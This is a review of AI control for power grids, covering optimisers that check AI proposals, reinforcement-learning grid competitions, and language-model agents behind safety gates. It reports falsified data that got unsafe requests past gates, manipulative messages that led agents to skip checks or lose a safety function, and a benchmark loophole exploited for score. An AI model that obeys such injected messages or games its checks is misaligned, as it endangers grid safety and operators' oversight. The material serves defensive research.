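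Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts. A line from a cheap, distant power station can carry at most 60, and an expensive local station can supply up to 70. An AI agent proposes taking 80 from the distant station and 20 from the local one. However persuasively the agent explains the savings, the optimiser rejects the proposal because 80 exceeds the line's limit, and returns the cheapest schedule that works, 60 from the distant station and 40 from the local one. The exact equations for a real grid are much harder to solve, and a solver may miss the cheapest schedule or find none before the deadline. But checking a schedule is easier than finding one, so an AI program that guesses good starting points could save time without weakening the check.

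Suppose the database gives the line's winter limit of 80 megawatts on a hot day, when the safe limit is lower. The agent's proposal passes and the line overheats. Or suppose an operator asks the agent to limit the flow on one line because a crew is working there, and the agent enters the limit for another line. The optimiser then solves the wrong problem. This is Wiener's incomplete purpose again. The guarantee assumes that the constraints are correct, so when an agent is allowed to write them, the guarantee depends on the agent getting them right, and the optimiser can't detect its mistakes.

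If the local station breaks down, only 60 megawatts can reach the city and no schedule satisfies every constraint. The optimiser can correctly report that there is no solution, but this doesn't settle which customers to disconnect. People must have decided that beforehand. Batteries pose a different problem, because a battery can discharge within its limits every hour of the afternoon and still be empty when demand peaks in the evening. The optimiser therefore has to plan for the whole day, using a forecast that may be wrong.

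The argument holds up best for dispatch, where the physics is well understood and the important limits are numbers. Engineers can read, debate and test a list of constraints, which they cannot do with billions of parameters. The argument is weaker for the AI's other job, explaining the schedule. A schedule can be safe while its explanation is false, and an operator who believes the explanation may make a wrong manual change an hour later, outside the optimiser's control.

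Dai and colleagues also prefer generative models that always turn the same starting point into the same output, because investigators can replay and audit them. That would help after an accident, but such a model can still give the same wrong output every time, and a sound safety check blocks a bad command whether or not chance played a part in it. They also quote the researcher Cummings, who takes the stronger view that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". The Simplex proof is a counterexample to that as a general rule, since it holds for any controller, even an unconscious pilot. How often such safety checks stop bad commands from language models has to be measured. Cummings's view is much harder to answer where nobody can specify what to check.

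## Reinforcement learning tested on simulated power grids

Operators of a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions, have to keep every line within its limit. They usually have some minutes to relieve an overload. Researchers have trained programs for this job with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total score. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that an untrained program cannot practise on the physical network because it would repeatedly black out the grid, so it needs a simulator.

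### The rules of the simulated grid

Nearly all the tests below use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. Time advances in five-minute steps. At each step the program receives data about the grid and chooses an action, and Grid2Op calculates the resulting power flows. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) sets out the rules in detail. The rules have four parts.

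- **Observations.** The program receives the output of every generator, the demand at every point, the way everything is connected, and the loading of every line. Loading is the flow divided by the line's limit, so 1 means full.
- **Actions.** The program can switch a line on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation, change what generators produce, or charge and discharge batteries. By default it may alter only one substation and one line per step, and must then leave that equipment alone for a while.
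- **Score.** During training the program earns a reward at every step. The simplest reward is 1 while the grid is running and 0 once it fails. Others subtract something for overloads and costs.
- **End.** An episode lasts a set time, often a week or a month. It ends early if any customer or generator loses its connection.

Training aims for the largest expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

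where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and γ a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37 per cent of its value. A hundred steps are just over eight hours, so a program that acts at noon gives fairly little weight to the evening peak.

The number of possible substation actions makes the problem hard. Each substation in Grid2Op normally has two busbars, which are metal bars that join lines, generators and customers. The substation is a single junction if everything is on one busbar, but becomes two if the operator spreads the connections over both. Each extra connection roughly doubles the number of arrangements. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 arrangements for a substation with seven connections, and over 65,000 for some single substations on larger grids.

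### One overload, two remedies

Suppose two generators at a substation produce 90 megawatts each, and two lines carry the 180 megawatts to a city. Each line can carry 100 megawatts, but power divides between them according to their electrical properties, regardless of their limits. Line 1 impedes the flow less, so it carries two thirds of the power, or 120 megawatts, while line 2 carries 60. The loading of line 1 is therefore 120/100, or 1.2.

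If the program does nothing, line 1 disconnects automatically after about 15 minutes. All 180 megawatts move to line 2, which disconnects as well, and the city loses its supply.

The program can prevent this by splitting the substation. It puts generator 1 and line 1 on one busbar, and generator 2 and line 2 on the other. Each line now carries 90 megawatts, a loading of 0.9. The city still receives 180 megawatts, and neither generator has changed its output.

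The other remedy is to shift some generation to a power station nearer the city. Line 1 carries two thirds of what the substation sends out, so the two generators must cut their combined output from 180 to 150 megawatts to bring line 1 back to its limit. The station nearer the city must supply the missing 30 megawatts. If its power costs €60 more per megawatt-hour, the remedy costs €1,800 an hour.

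Switching costs almost nothing because the circuit breakers are already there. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) note in *Power Grid Topology Control* that many breakers can survive tens of thousands of operations, and they consider switching badly underused. One reason is that there are too many arrangements for conventional optimisation to search in time. Another is that a split can leave the grid more fragile. In the example, generator 1 now depends entirely on line 1.

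A learning program finds such a move by accident, because early in training it picks actions almost at random. Episodes in which it splits the substation last longer and earn more reward, so the training algorithm makes the program more likely to choose that action when the readings are similar.

### The RTE competitions

In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them on scenarios the teams had not seen.

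| Competition | Substations | What was new | A winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching only | Neural network proposes actions, simulator picks one |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | Neural network for substations, fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
| Later in 2020 | 36 and 118 | Attacks on lines, varying shares of renewable energy | Neural network proposes actions, simulator picks one |
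| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Neural network, simulator and rules |
| 2022 | 118 | Batteries, under 3 per cent fossil fuel | Tree search with a neural network, optimiser for generation |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of 2022 | Neural network, optimiser and rules |

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the later 2020 competition was scored. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, and getting through a scenario scored 80. Another 20 points were available for reducing operating costs, but no team earned any of them. RTE's own expert system, a program of hand-written rules, scored about 25 on the track with simulated attacks. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won that track with a score of 59 and the track with unfamiliar energy mixes with 51.

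How much of this was due to learning depends on the track. On the track with attacks, the best program without learning came fifth with 41 points, 18 behind Baidu. On the other track, a simple expert system that tested 200 switching actions in the simulator came second with 49 points, less than two behind the winner.

Baidu's program performed most impressively in a December scenario. At 6 a.m. the simulated attacker disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of one region, and demand kept rising until 10 a.m. The program made 20 changes in four hours, some of them in sequences of three to five that human operators would find hard even to study. No other program kept the grid running through this period. Baidu's program then failed after another attack, which Marot and colleagues thought a human could most probably have handled.

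In 2021 RTE held a contest in which programs had to raise an alarm when they were about to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules, which gave each program a limited "attention budget" for alarms. An alarm counted if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35, so that an operator would have time to study the problem. A program lost 200 points on the alarm score for a blackout without a useful alarm. The two best programs each got through 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four. No human operators took part, so the contest did not test whether one could have saved the grid after an alarm.

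### Why the winners did not rely on learning alone

By 2025 the successful programs had a good deal in common. According to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), they typically combined expert rules, learning and brute-force simulation, and most acted only when the grid was in danger. A typical program works like this:

1. If no line is close to its limit, it does nothing, or returns the grid to its normal layout. It reconnects any line that it can.
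2. If a line is close to its limit, a neural network proposes a short list of actions.
3. The simulator calculates what each action would do to the flows.
4. The program takes the action with the best result. If no switching action is good enough, it may change generation.

The do-nothing rule helps because it gives a program fewer chances to make a fatal choice. A four-week episode has 8,064 steps. If a program makes a fatal choice once in every 1,000 decisions and decides freely at every step, its chance of surviving the episode is about 1 in 3,200. If the rule lets it act in only 5 per cent of the steps, the chance is about 2 in 3. On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues found that the rule raised the share of the month survived from 7 to 86 per cent for one standard algorithm and from 74 to 99 per cent for another. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement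 learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, put such rules ahead of the neural network in the sample program for the 2022 competition, because simple rules are enough most of the time.

A different weakness is that a neural network rates actions using estimates drawn from past episodes. The simulator corrects this by calculating what an action would do now. All of the top ten teams on both tracks of the later 2020 competition used the simulator to check their actions. Van der Sar and colleagues found only one program in the series up to 2023 that did not, a joint winner in 2019 on the smallest grid.

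*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared methods on the same small grid. PPO in the table is a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another learns to evaluate them, much like the adaptive critics that Venayagamoorthy proposed for power grids. DQN learns a value for each action and chooses the action with the highest value. Tree search uses the simulator to explore sequences of actions, as chess programs explore sequences of moves.

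| Controller | Share of the four weeks survived |
|---|---|
| DQN | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing generation | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, trained in stages | 51.2% |
| PPO with tuning and hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search with a neural network | 92.8% |
| The same, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

These are the best results from each training run, so they somewhat overstate how well every method performs. Even so, plain DQN did far worse than leaving the grid alone. Tree search without guidance from a trained network still survived about 90 per cent of the time. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning is not enough, and that the "intelligence" may lie more in the search and the physics than in what the program learned.

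Reinforcement learning helped Huawei's team finish second on the 2020 attack track. The team began with an expert program that scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and reinforcement learning then raised the network's score to nearly 50. Imitation had only made the expert's choices faster to compute, whereas reinforcement learning found better ones, probably because it rewarded actions whose benefits came hours later.

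The programs that came second and third in 2022, on a grid with 40 per cent renewable energy, did not use machine learning. One searched a list of 314 switching actions and used an optimiser to set generation. The other tried 1,000 random line-switching actions, combined with changes to generation, and chose the combination that most reduced the worst loading. This counts against Venayagamoorthy's claim that such grids need machines that learn, at least for managing overloads, although both programs were more elaborate than the control most grids have now.

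### Larger grids and hard limits

RL2Grid, a benchmark that researchers at MIT, RTE and other grid operators built on Grid2Op, tests standard learning algorithms without search. On the 14-substation grid, the best algorithm kept the grid running for almost the whole month. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, no algorithm lasted more than 29 per cent of the month, or about nine days, even with hand-written rules and only 50 switching actions to choose from. Training stopped after 48 hours, so longer training might improve the results. But the competition winners worked on grids of the same sizes, and their main additions were search and simulation.

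Marchesini and colleagues also tried to teach an algorithm to respect safety limits. One version forbade any loss of supply or any break-up of the grid, and another capped the total amount of overloading. The method subtracts a penalty from the score:

score = reward − λ × (violations − permitted violations)

The penalty weight λ rises for as long as the program breaks the limit, which discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. The algorithm failed to control even the 14-substation grid, and it overloaded lines more than the version without limits did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the penalties made the learning problem so hard that the program never learned to do anything well.

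The alternative is to enforce the limits with a separate check rather than through learning, as runtime assurance does. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a trained program proposed actions, and a "shield" simulated each one and replaced any that would overload a line. After a forced line outage, the program without a shield failed within about 50 steps, or four hours, on average. A two-level version with the shield, in which the learned part set broad goals, lasted all 200 steps.

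Malik's results do not support his description of safety under this arrangement as a hard guarantee. In normal operation the simpler shielded program survived an average of 188 steps out of 200, so some episodes still ended in failure. A likely cause is that the shield checks only a short way ahead, so it can miss a grid that has not yet failed but can no longer be saved. The tests were also small, with 20 to 30 episodes of less than 17 hours each.

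### AI4REALNET

The European project AI4REALNET covers railways and air traffic as well as power grids. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*. Its partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT. Its main product is an assistant that shows operators recommendations they can adopt or ignore, together with software that tries to predict when the AI will fail.

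By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios across three simulators, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service. In one result, a program that learned by imitation outperformed programs trained with deep reinforcement learning, and its decisions were easier to explain. The railway work also combines learning with search. A slow method finds the best routes for a set of trains, and a much faster planner learns to approximate them. For air traffic, the project developed an interactive method for dividing airspace into sectors while leaving people in control of the result.

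AI4REALNET also revived the grid competition in 2026, on the 118-substation network. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries, which had no learned decision rule. The entry combines a library of useful substation arrangements, quick estimates of what would happen if a line opened, and an optimiser for generation. It simulates each candidate action ten minutes ahead and chooses the one that best combines low congestion, little wasted renewable energy and small changes to generation. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios.

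Part of that success came from a quirk in the rules. The simulated attacker cancels an attack on a region if any line it could target there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid can spare it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this works only because of the benchmark's rule. In a real storm, a line that is already out protects nothing and leaves the grid weaker. The tactic is a small, harmless example of Wiener's incomplete purpose. The researchers exploited the rule deliberately, but a program trained by trial and error could find a similar loophole without its makers noticing, because its only feedback is the score.

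### What the simulator leaves out

In these tests the program receives the exact condition of the grid, and it checks its actions with essentially the same equations that determine what happens next. The main unknown is the next disturbance. A control room works from a state estimate, which is software's best calculation of the grid's condition from incomplete and noisy measurements. If a line appears to be at 97 per cent of its limit but the real flow is 5 per cent above the estimate, the line is already overloaded, and the simulation will wrongly show some actions to be safe. Since the winning programs depend so heavily on this check, their scores probably overstate how well they would do with imperfect data.

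Grid2Op also simplifies the equipment. It handles voltage and the balance between supply and demand automatically, so the tests provide no evidence about frequency control or protection. Marchesini and colleagues, who include engineers from three grid operators, list other differences between the simulator and real grids. Real grids can have thousands of junctions, operators cannot connect every line to every busbar, and engineers disagree about how often a breaker can safely switch. Operators also do everything they can to stop a line overheating, whereas the simulator leaves an overloaded line connected for some minutes before disconnecting it.

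Simulations include rare events only if somebody adds them. One program from the spring 2020 competition scored 58 under the original rules and 19 when the organisers added attacks. Baidu's later program, which had trained against attacks, fell only from 71 to 61. Training on a danger clearly helps, but the 2021 attacker disconnected one line at a time from a list of ten, so no program was tested on a storm that brought down two lines together. Grid operators normally require that the system survive the loss of *any* single component. With 186 lines and 62 generators, that means checking 248 possible failures for each proposed action, while the competitions sample a few at random.

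The number of scenarios also limits the conclusions. If a controller completed all 208 of the 2026 scenarios, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence, by the same arithmetic used for failure-free hours, only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 70 similar scenarios. A blackout rate close to that would be unacceptable on a real grid.

Finally, experienced operators use knowledge that no model includes, as Marot and colleagues acknowledged when they designed the 2021 contest. An operator might know that a certain breaker sticks in cold weather, or that a neighbouring control room is slow to answer at shift change. A program that relies on that breaker loses no points in simulation. Operators could catch such mistakes if they understood why the program recommended an action. This is one reason *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats auditable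 recommendations as a requirement separate from good benchmark results.

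## Language-model agents tested in simulated grids and control rooms

A language-model agent can recommend an action and explain why, whereas a program trained by reinforcement learning gives no reason for its recommendation. The agent is a large language model that plans steps and calls other software to carry them out. An engineer can instruct it in plain English and read its explanation afterwards. Because the agent can misread a request or invent a number, most designs have it interpret the request but leave the calculations to conventional engineering software. A safety gate, a check outside the agent, must approve an action before it reaches the equipment, and a person may have to approve it too. Researchers have tested this design mainly in simulation, with good results when the data are correct. When the data are wrong, the agent and the gate can make the same mistake.

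### One request, step by step

GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, covers the first part of this process. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who wants to know what it would cost to lose the line between buses 37 and 40 on a standard 118-bus test grid. A bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. GridMind handles the request as follows.

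1. The language model identifies the grid and the line, and checks whether it already has a solution for the grid with every line in service.
2. It removes the line from a copy of the grid model and writes a structured command for the solver, the program that calculates power flows.
3. The solver finds the cheapest generation schedule that works without the line.
4. Ordinary code checks that the solver reached a solution, that supply matches demand, and that voltages and flows are within limits. If a check fails, GridMind changes the solver's settings, tries another method or asks the engineer to clarify.
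5. The language model compares costs and voltages with and without the line and writes a reply. Every figure in the reply should come from the solver's stored output.

GridMind analyses the grid but does not operate it. Before the line could be opened for real, a safety gate would have to recalculate the effect with code that the agent cannot change, and then an operator would have to approve the action. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, uses the term "bounded deployment" for AI that has limited permissions, reaches equipment only through other software, can have its actions undone, and needs human approval.

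Most of the delay comes from the language model. In one log, GridMind took 33 seconds to reply when a user asked it to solve the 118-bus grid. The solver took 3.4 seconds, and the model took 26 to write up the result. A 33-second reply is fast enough for planning and most dispatch.

Few of these systems have a full safety gate. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, assesses whether each one applies an explicit check and fails safely or only passes on the solver's output. It rates GridMind's check as implicit and Grid-Agent's as partial. PowerGraph-LLM has no check and no solver, because the language model predicts the power flows itself. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes another system, distinct from GridMind, that assesses how a new connection would affect the grid. This system adds fixed rules as guardrails and compares its finished reply with the solver's figures.

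### Success rates and typical errors

All six language models that Jin and colleagues tested solved the 118-bus scheduling problem every time. The models had to choose the right tool and report its results, so the score mainly shows that they can call a solver reliably. They differed on a task that required judgement, which was to name the five lines whose loss would be most serious. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, replaced one line with another and reported 165 per cent. Either the other five missed the worst case or GPT-5 Mini raised a false alarm. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to show which, although they could have produced one by simulating the loss of each line in turn and sorting the results.

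The log of the 33-second run contains a different error. GridMind's reply listed 4,242 megawatts of demand but only 3,868 megawatts of generation, which is impossible on a grid with no other supply. The language model generated a warning about the gap and a recommendation to check the figures, but the automatic checks had passed the result. A likely cause is that the total left out a generator, since the log lists 53 and the published description of the grid lists 54. If so, the schedule was sound and only the total was wrong, but an operator could not have known that from the reply.

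*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) both analyses the grid and proposes repairs, dividing the work among five agents. The first lists problems, such as overloaded lines and low voltages. The second, a planner, proposes a set of actions. It is instructed to try switching lines first, then batteries, and to cut demand only as a last resort. A third agent tries the plan on a simulated copy of the grid, a validator checks the outcome, and a summariser explains the solution. If the plan makes matters worse, the copy returns to its earlier state and the planner tries again.

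With four of the six language models tested, Grid-Agent solved every problem, including one with 29 simultaneous violations on a 69-bus grid. With the two smallest models, it solved 63 and 44 per cent. The weaker one, GPT-4.1 Nano, almost never cut demand, which may explain its failures on problems that could be solved no other way. A problem counted as solved if every violation was removed, regardless of cost. Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared the plans with those of a conventional optimiser, so their results do not show whether using a language model has any advantage. The planner may also add a battery at any bus it chooses, an option available to an engineer deciding where to build storage but not to an operator with an overloaded line.

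*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison in a harder test. It asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of failures among 46 lines and transformers on a 39-bus grid. An agent could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs and then had to report the 20 worst. A hidden program with the results for all 1,035 scored the answers and gave no credit for pairs the agent hadn't simulated.

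| Method | Pairs simulated | Share of the 20 worst found | Share found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% | 8% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 13% | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1% | 1% |

The simple rule, which involves no AI, was one of the tools the agents could call, and GPT-5.5 would have done better on average by always following it. Many of the other errors had little to do with electricity. Command-R found some severe pairs but submitted a report in only one of eight runs, and Mistral-Nemo stopped early and repeated checks it had already made. No agent tried to make the grid safer by changing generation, although they had a tool for it. The test used simplified physics that ignores voltage. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, so newer agents may score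 higher.

Agents did much better on a companion benchmark with narrower tasks. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave them a computer model of a solar plant that failed all eight of its quality tests because its controller responded too strongly. The agents could change only four gains and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, usually by cutting the gains roughly tenfold on the first attempt. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

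In the second task, an agent had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they had trouble operating the simulator, not because they misjudged the short circuits. Typical completion times ranged from about 6 to 12 minutes. The prompt set out the procedure in seven steps, and an engineer could have simulated all ten short circuits, so the task tests routine work more than the ability to search many cases.

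### When the agent and the gate share false data

None of these tests gave an agent wrong data, but *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) did so deliberately, on a simulated feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar systems. A feeder carries power from a substation to the customers in one area. Solar systems that send power into it raise the voltage nearby, so the operator sometimes limits their output. In the study, groups of two to five solar systems sent requests to produce more.

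The voltage must not rise more than 5 per cent above its nominal value, so the limit on a 120-volt supply is 126 volts. Xia generated 1,654 requests, all close to that limit. Granting an unsafe request in full would raise the highest voltage to between 126.1 and 127.8 volts, while granting a safe one would leave it between 124.8 and 125.9.

One simulation stood in for the real feeder, and the agent and the gate had no direct access to it. They received the information an operator would have, which was network records, demand forecasts, readings from a few instruments and the solar systems' own reports. Software turned these into a state estimate. The ordinary gate predicted the voltage after a requested change, and approved the request if that voltage was within the limit and standard tests found no suspicious data. With correct data it worked well, approving only 3 per cent of unsafe requests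 and refusing only 3 per cent of safe ones.

Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified the solar systems' reports. The ordinary gate approved 95 per cent of the 147 unsafe requests in this part of the study, and the tests for suspicious data hardly reacted. Any agent that relied on the same estimate would have agreed with the gate, so its agreement would have added no assurance. This is another common-cause failure, but here the shared fault is in the data.

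| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with false data | Safe requests refused, with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| With a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| With a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Recalculates from new readings by the solar systems | 82% | 18% |
| Compares independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates from independent meters | 3% | 21% |
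| Recalculates from independent meters, then makes a trial step | 3% | 22% |

A stricter voltage limit helped little. A 1 per cent margin lowers the limit to 124.8 volts, which rejects every safe request in the study and still accepts more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Asking the solar systems for new readings did not help much either, because the attacker falsified those too.

Independent readings from customers' electricity meters helped a great deal, but only when the gate added the predicted voltage rise to the meter reading and checked the total against the limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the falsified estimate puts the voltage at 124.4 volts when it is actually 125.0, and the request would add 1.4. The ordinary gate predicts 125.8 and approves the request, which takes the feeder to 126.4, over the limit. A customer's meter reads 125.1. The 0.7-volt difference from the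 estimate is not alarming, because meters are typically wrong by about 0.4 volts. But adding the predicted rise to the meter reading gives 126.5, so the gate refuses the request.

Xia's independent gate makes this calculation at the four points with the largest predicted rise in voltage. If the request passes, the gate carries out a quarter or half of it as a trial and compares the change in voltage with the prediction. The whole procedure approved 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests, and none of those approved exceeded the limit by more than half a per cent.

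The full procedure also refused 22 per cent of safe requests. If a meter reads 0.4 volts too high, a request that would end at 125.8 volts appears to end at 126.2, which is over the limit. Most refusals were therefore of requests that came very near the limit. Without the trial step, the gate refused 56 per cent of safe requests within a quarter of a per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those between three quarters and one per cent below it. Adding meters involves the same compromise as making a relay more sensitive. Going from one meter to sixteen reduced the full procedure's approvals of unsafe requests from 19 to 0.2 per cent, but raised its refusals of safe ones from 11 to 37 per cent.

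An alternative is to feed the meter readings into the state estimate. When Xia adjusted both methods to refuse about equally many safe requests, this estimate let through 32 per cent of unsafe requests and direct recalculation let through 8 per cent, because the many false readings in the estimate outweighed the four true ones. Giving all the solar reports less weight reduced the estimate's figure to 10 per cent, not clearly different from 8, but the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust. The reweighted estimate did better than direct recalculation when the attacker controlled only the systems making the request.

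### Targeted attacks and ordinary mistakes

The independent gate still relied partly on the solar systems' reports to predict the voltage rise, and the first attacks designed for it got 87 per cent of unsafe requests approved. Xia removed this reliance by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands. On the same fresh set of cases, attacks designed for the repaired gate got 20 per cent of unsafe requests approved, compared with 11 per cent for attacks aimed at the ordinary gate. The 3.1 per cent figure came from other cases and a narrower range of attacks, so the 20 per cent is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. Few of these approvals were serious, and only 1.7 per cent of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a per cent got through. But the simulated attacker chose from a fixed list of methods, and a real one might find others.

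Such attackers are plausible. Xia notes that in 2025 security researchers disclosed 46 weaknesses in the equipment and cloud services of three major solar manufacturers. AI may also make skilled attackers more common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, though with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave a head start.

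Mistakes in the records can mislead a gate even without an attacker. The feeder has three phases, carried on separate wires with different voltages. If the records put a solar system on the wrong phase, the gate predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. In such cases the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the independent gate 12 per cent. The independent gate helped less here than against false data because the meters' phase labels come from the same records. The trial step catches some of these mistakes, but a small step may change the voltage too little to stand out from meter errors.

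When the impedance of a feeder branch was 60 per cent higher than recorded, the ordinary gate approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 10 per cent. Standard tests caught larger errors, such as a wrong switch position, but the ordinary gate then refused every safe request until somebody corrected the record. Another gate, TwinGridShield, had a similar weakness. Xia reports that it released no actions that its own rule classed as unsafe, but accepted 30 per cent of unsafe actions when the recorded line limits were 20 per cent too high.

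### Claude models as operators

Xia also had three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, make the decisions. They could run the state estimate, predict the effect of a change, read up to 12 independent meters and make one trial step. They could approve a request in full or in part, refuse it, or pass it to a person. Xia expected them to fail the way the ordinary gate had, because they worked from the same estimate.

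With no instruction to check, the models read the independent meters in 89 to 100 per cent of runs. When the data were falsified, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation, while a simple script that trusted the estimate caused one every time. The 1,500 runs cost $61, or about 4 cents each.

The checking was voluntary, however, and a false message could weaken it. When a note from the company managing the solar systems said that verification was not required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, but none where the voltage was due to rise most. Opus made no such mistake. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated nuclear control room, where manipulative messages led teams of language-model operators to lose a critical safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 per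 cent of attack sessions.

Wrong phase records also misled the models. Across 23 unsafe requests, Haiku's decisions caused four violations, Sonnet's one and Opus's none. With a checking procedure written into the prompt, the counts were one, four and two, but the differences could easily be chance. A script that followed the procedure exactly caused six violations, so following the procedure more closely would not have solved the problem. Rules short enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

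The models were cautious even when the data were correct and the requests safe, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the solar power requested, mostly because they approved requests in part. The trusting script combined with the independent gate released 96 per cent but was slightly less safe, since 3 to 7 per cent of unsafe requests still caused violations under attack. When Xia applied the gate to the models' own decisions, no unsafe requests caused violations.

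In the last experiment, Haiku and Sonnet received the gate as a tool. In half the runs they could act without using it, and in the other half the simulated grid carried out only approvals that the gate had certified. Making the check compulsory changed little because the models already used it, Haiku in 93 per cent of voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them. Haiku caused 10 violations in 164 unsafe requests when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet caused 11 and 14. These differences could easily be due to chance. In nearly every case the gate had certified the action, usually because of wrong phase records, so requiring the models to use the gate could not prevent the violation.

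By contrast, a careless script that never used the gate caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary. When the check was compulsory, the script caused none, but it also released no solar power because it never obtained a certificate. The requirement reduced the Claude models' safe output by 2 to 5 percentage points, which seems acceptable for an operator who cannot be sure that the next model will be as careful.

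Xia's results come from one simulated feeder at isolated moments, one family of language models, and attackers who did not adapt to the models' checking. Reading customers' meters on demand also takes minutes in practice. Other research has similar gaps. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on power grids, vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. In all four fields they found too few safety guarantees under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, no standard tests of trustworthiness, and too little runtime monitoring and human oversight. Thapa and colleagues add that researchers often test offline with models they can inspect, whereas infrastructure has to run continuously, on old equipment and with software its operators cannot inspect.

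### Checking what agents tell each other

When several agents work in sequence, each may treat the previous one's output as fact. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) examines a chain of three agents that makes decisions every 15 minutes for a simulated rural power network. The first agent forecasts demand and renewable output, the second estimates voltages, and the third, a dispatcher, sets the batteries and limits renewable generation. Bahi and Masrur introduced errors such as wrong units, reversed signs, out-of-date messages, and explanations that did not match the action. In the worst case, a wrong unit in the dispatcher's message pushed seven buses above the voltage limit, although every measurement was correct and no agent had reported an error.

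GridAnchor compares each message with the measurements, the other messages and a simplified model of the physics. For example, if the forecasts imply that the whole network needs 4 megawatts but the substation meter shows 9, something is wrong. GridAnchor then replaces the doubtful figures and reruns the later agents. If the dispatcher's message still looks wrong, an optimiser makes the smallest change to the command that should keep voltages within limits.

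On 16 simulated test days, the unprotected agents carried out about 38 faulty commands, and 0.07 per cent of voltages were outside the limits. With GridAnchor there were no faulty commands and no violations. Two simpler checks each left only 0.0002 per cent of voltages outside the limits. One was a conventional test for bad data, combined with the same repair procedure, and the other was a direct simulation of each command. Sending every command through the optimiser without trying to detect errors also prevented all violations, but it wasted 50 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 33 for GridAnchor. Detecting errors therefore did more to save energy than to improve safety. It also helped to locate faults, as GridAnchor identified the right agent in 82 per cent of the steps with an introduced error.

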